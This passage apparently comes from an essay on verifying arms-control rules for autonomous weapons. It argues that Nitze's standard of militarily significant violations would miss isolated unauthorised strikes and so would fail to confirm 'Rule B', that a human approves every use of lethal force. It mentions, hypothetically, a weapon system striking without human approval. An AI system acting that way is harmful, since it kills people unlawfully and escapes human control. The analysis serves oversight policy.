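One unauthorised strike could break Rule B and kill people unlawfully without changing the balance of power. A rival applying Nitze's standard might accept missing isolated violations and look instead for an army that had stopped asking for human approval altogether. That would be reasonable for military security, but it would largely fail to verify that a human had decided on every use of lethal force, as Rule B requires.
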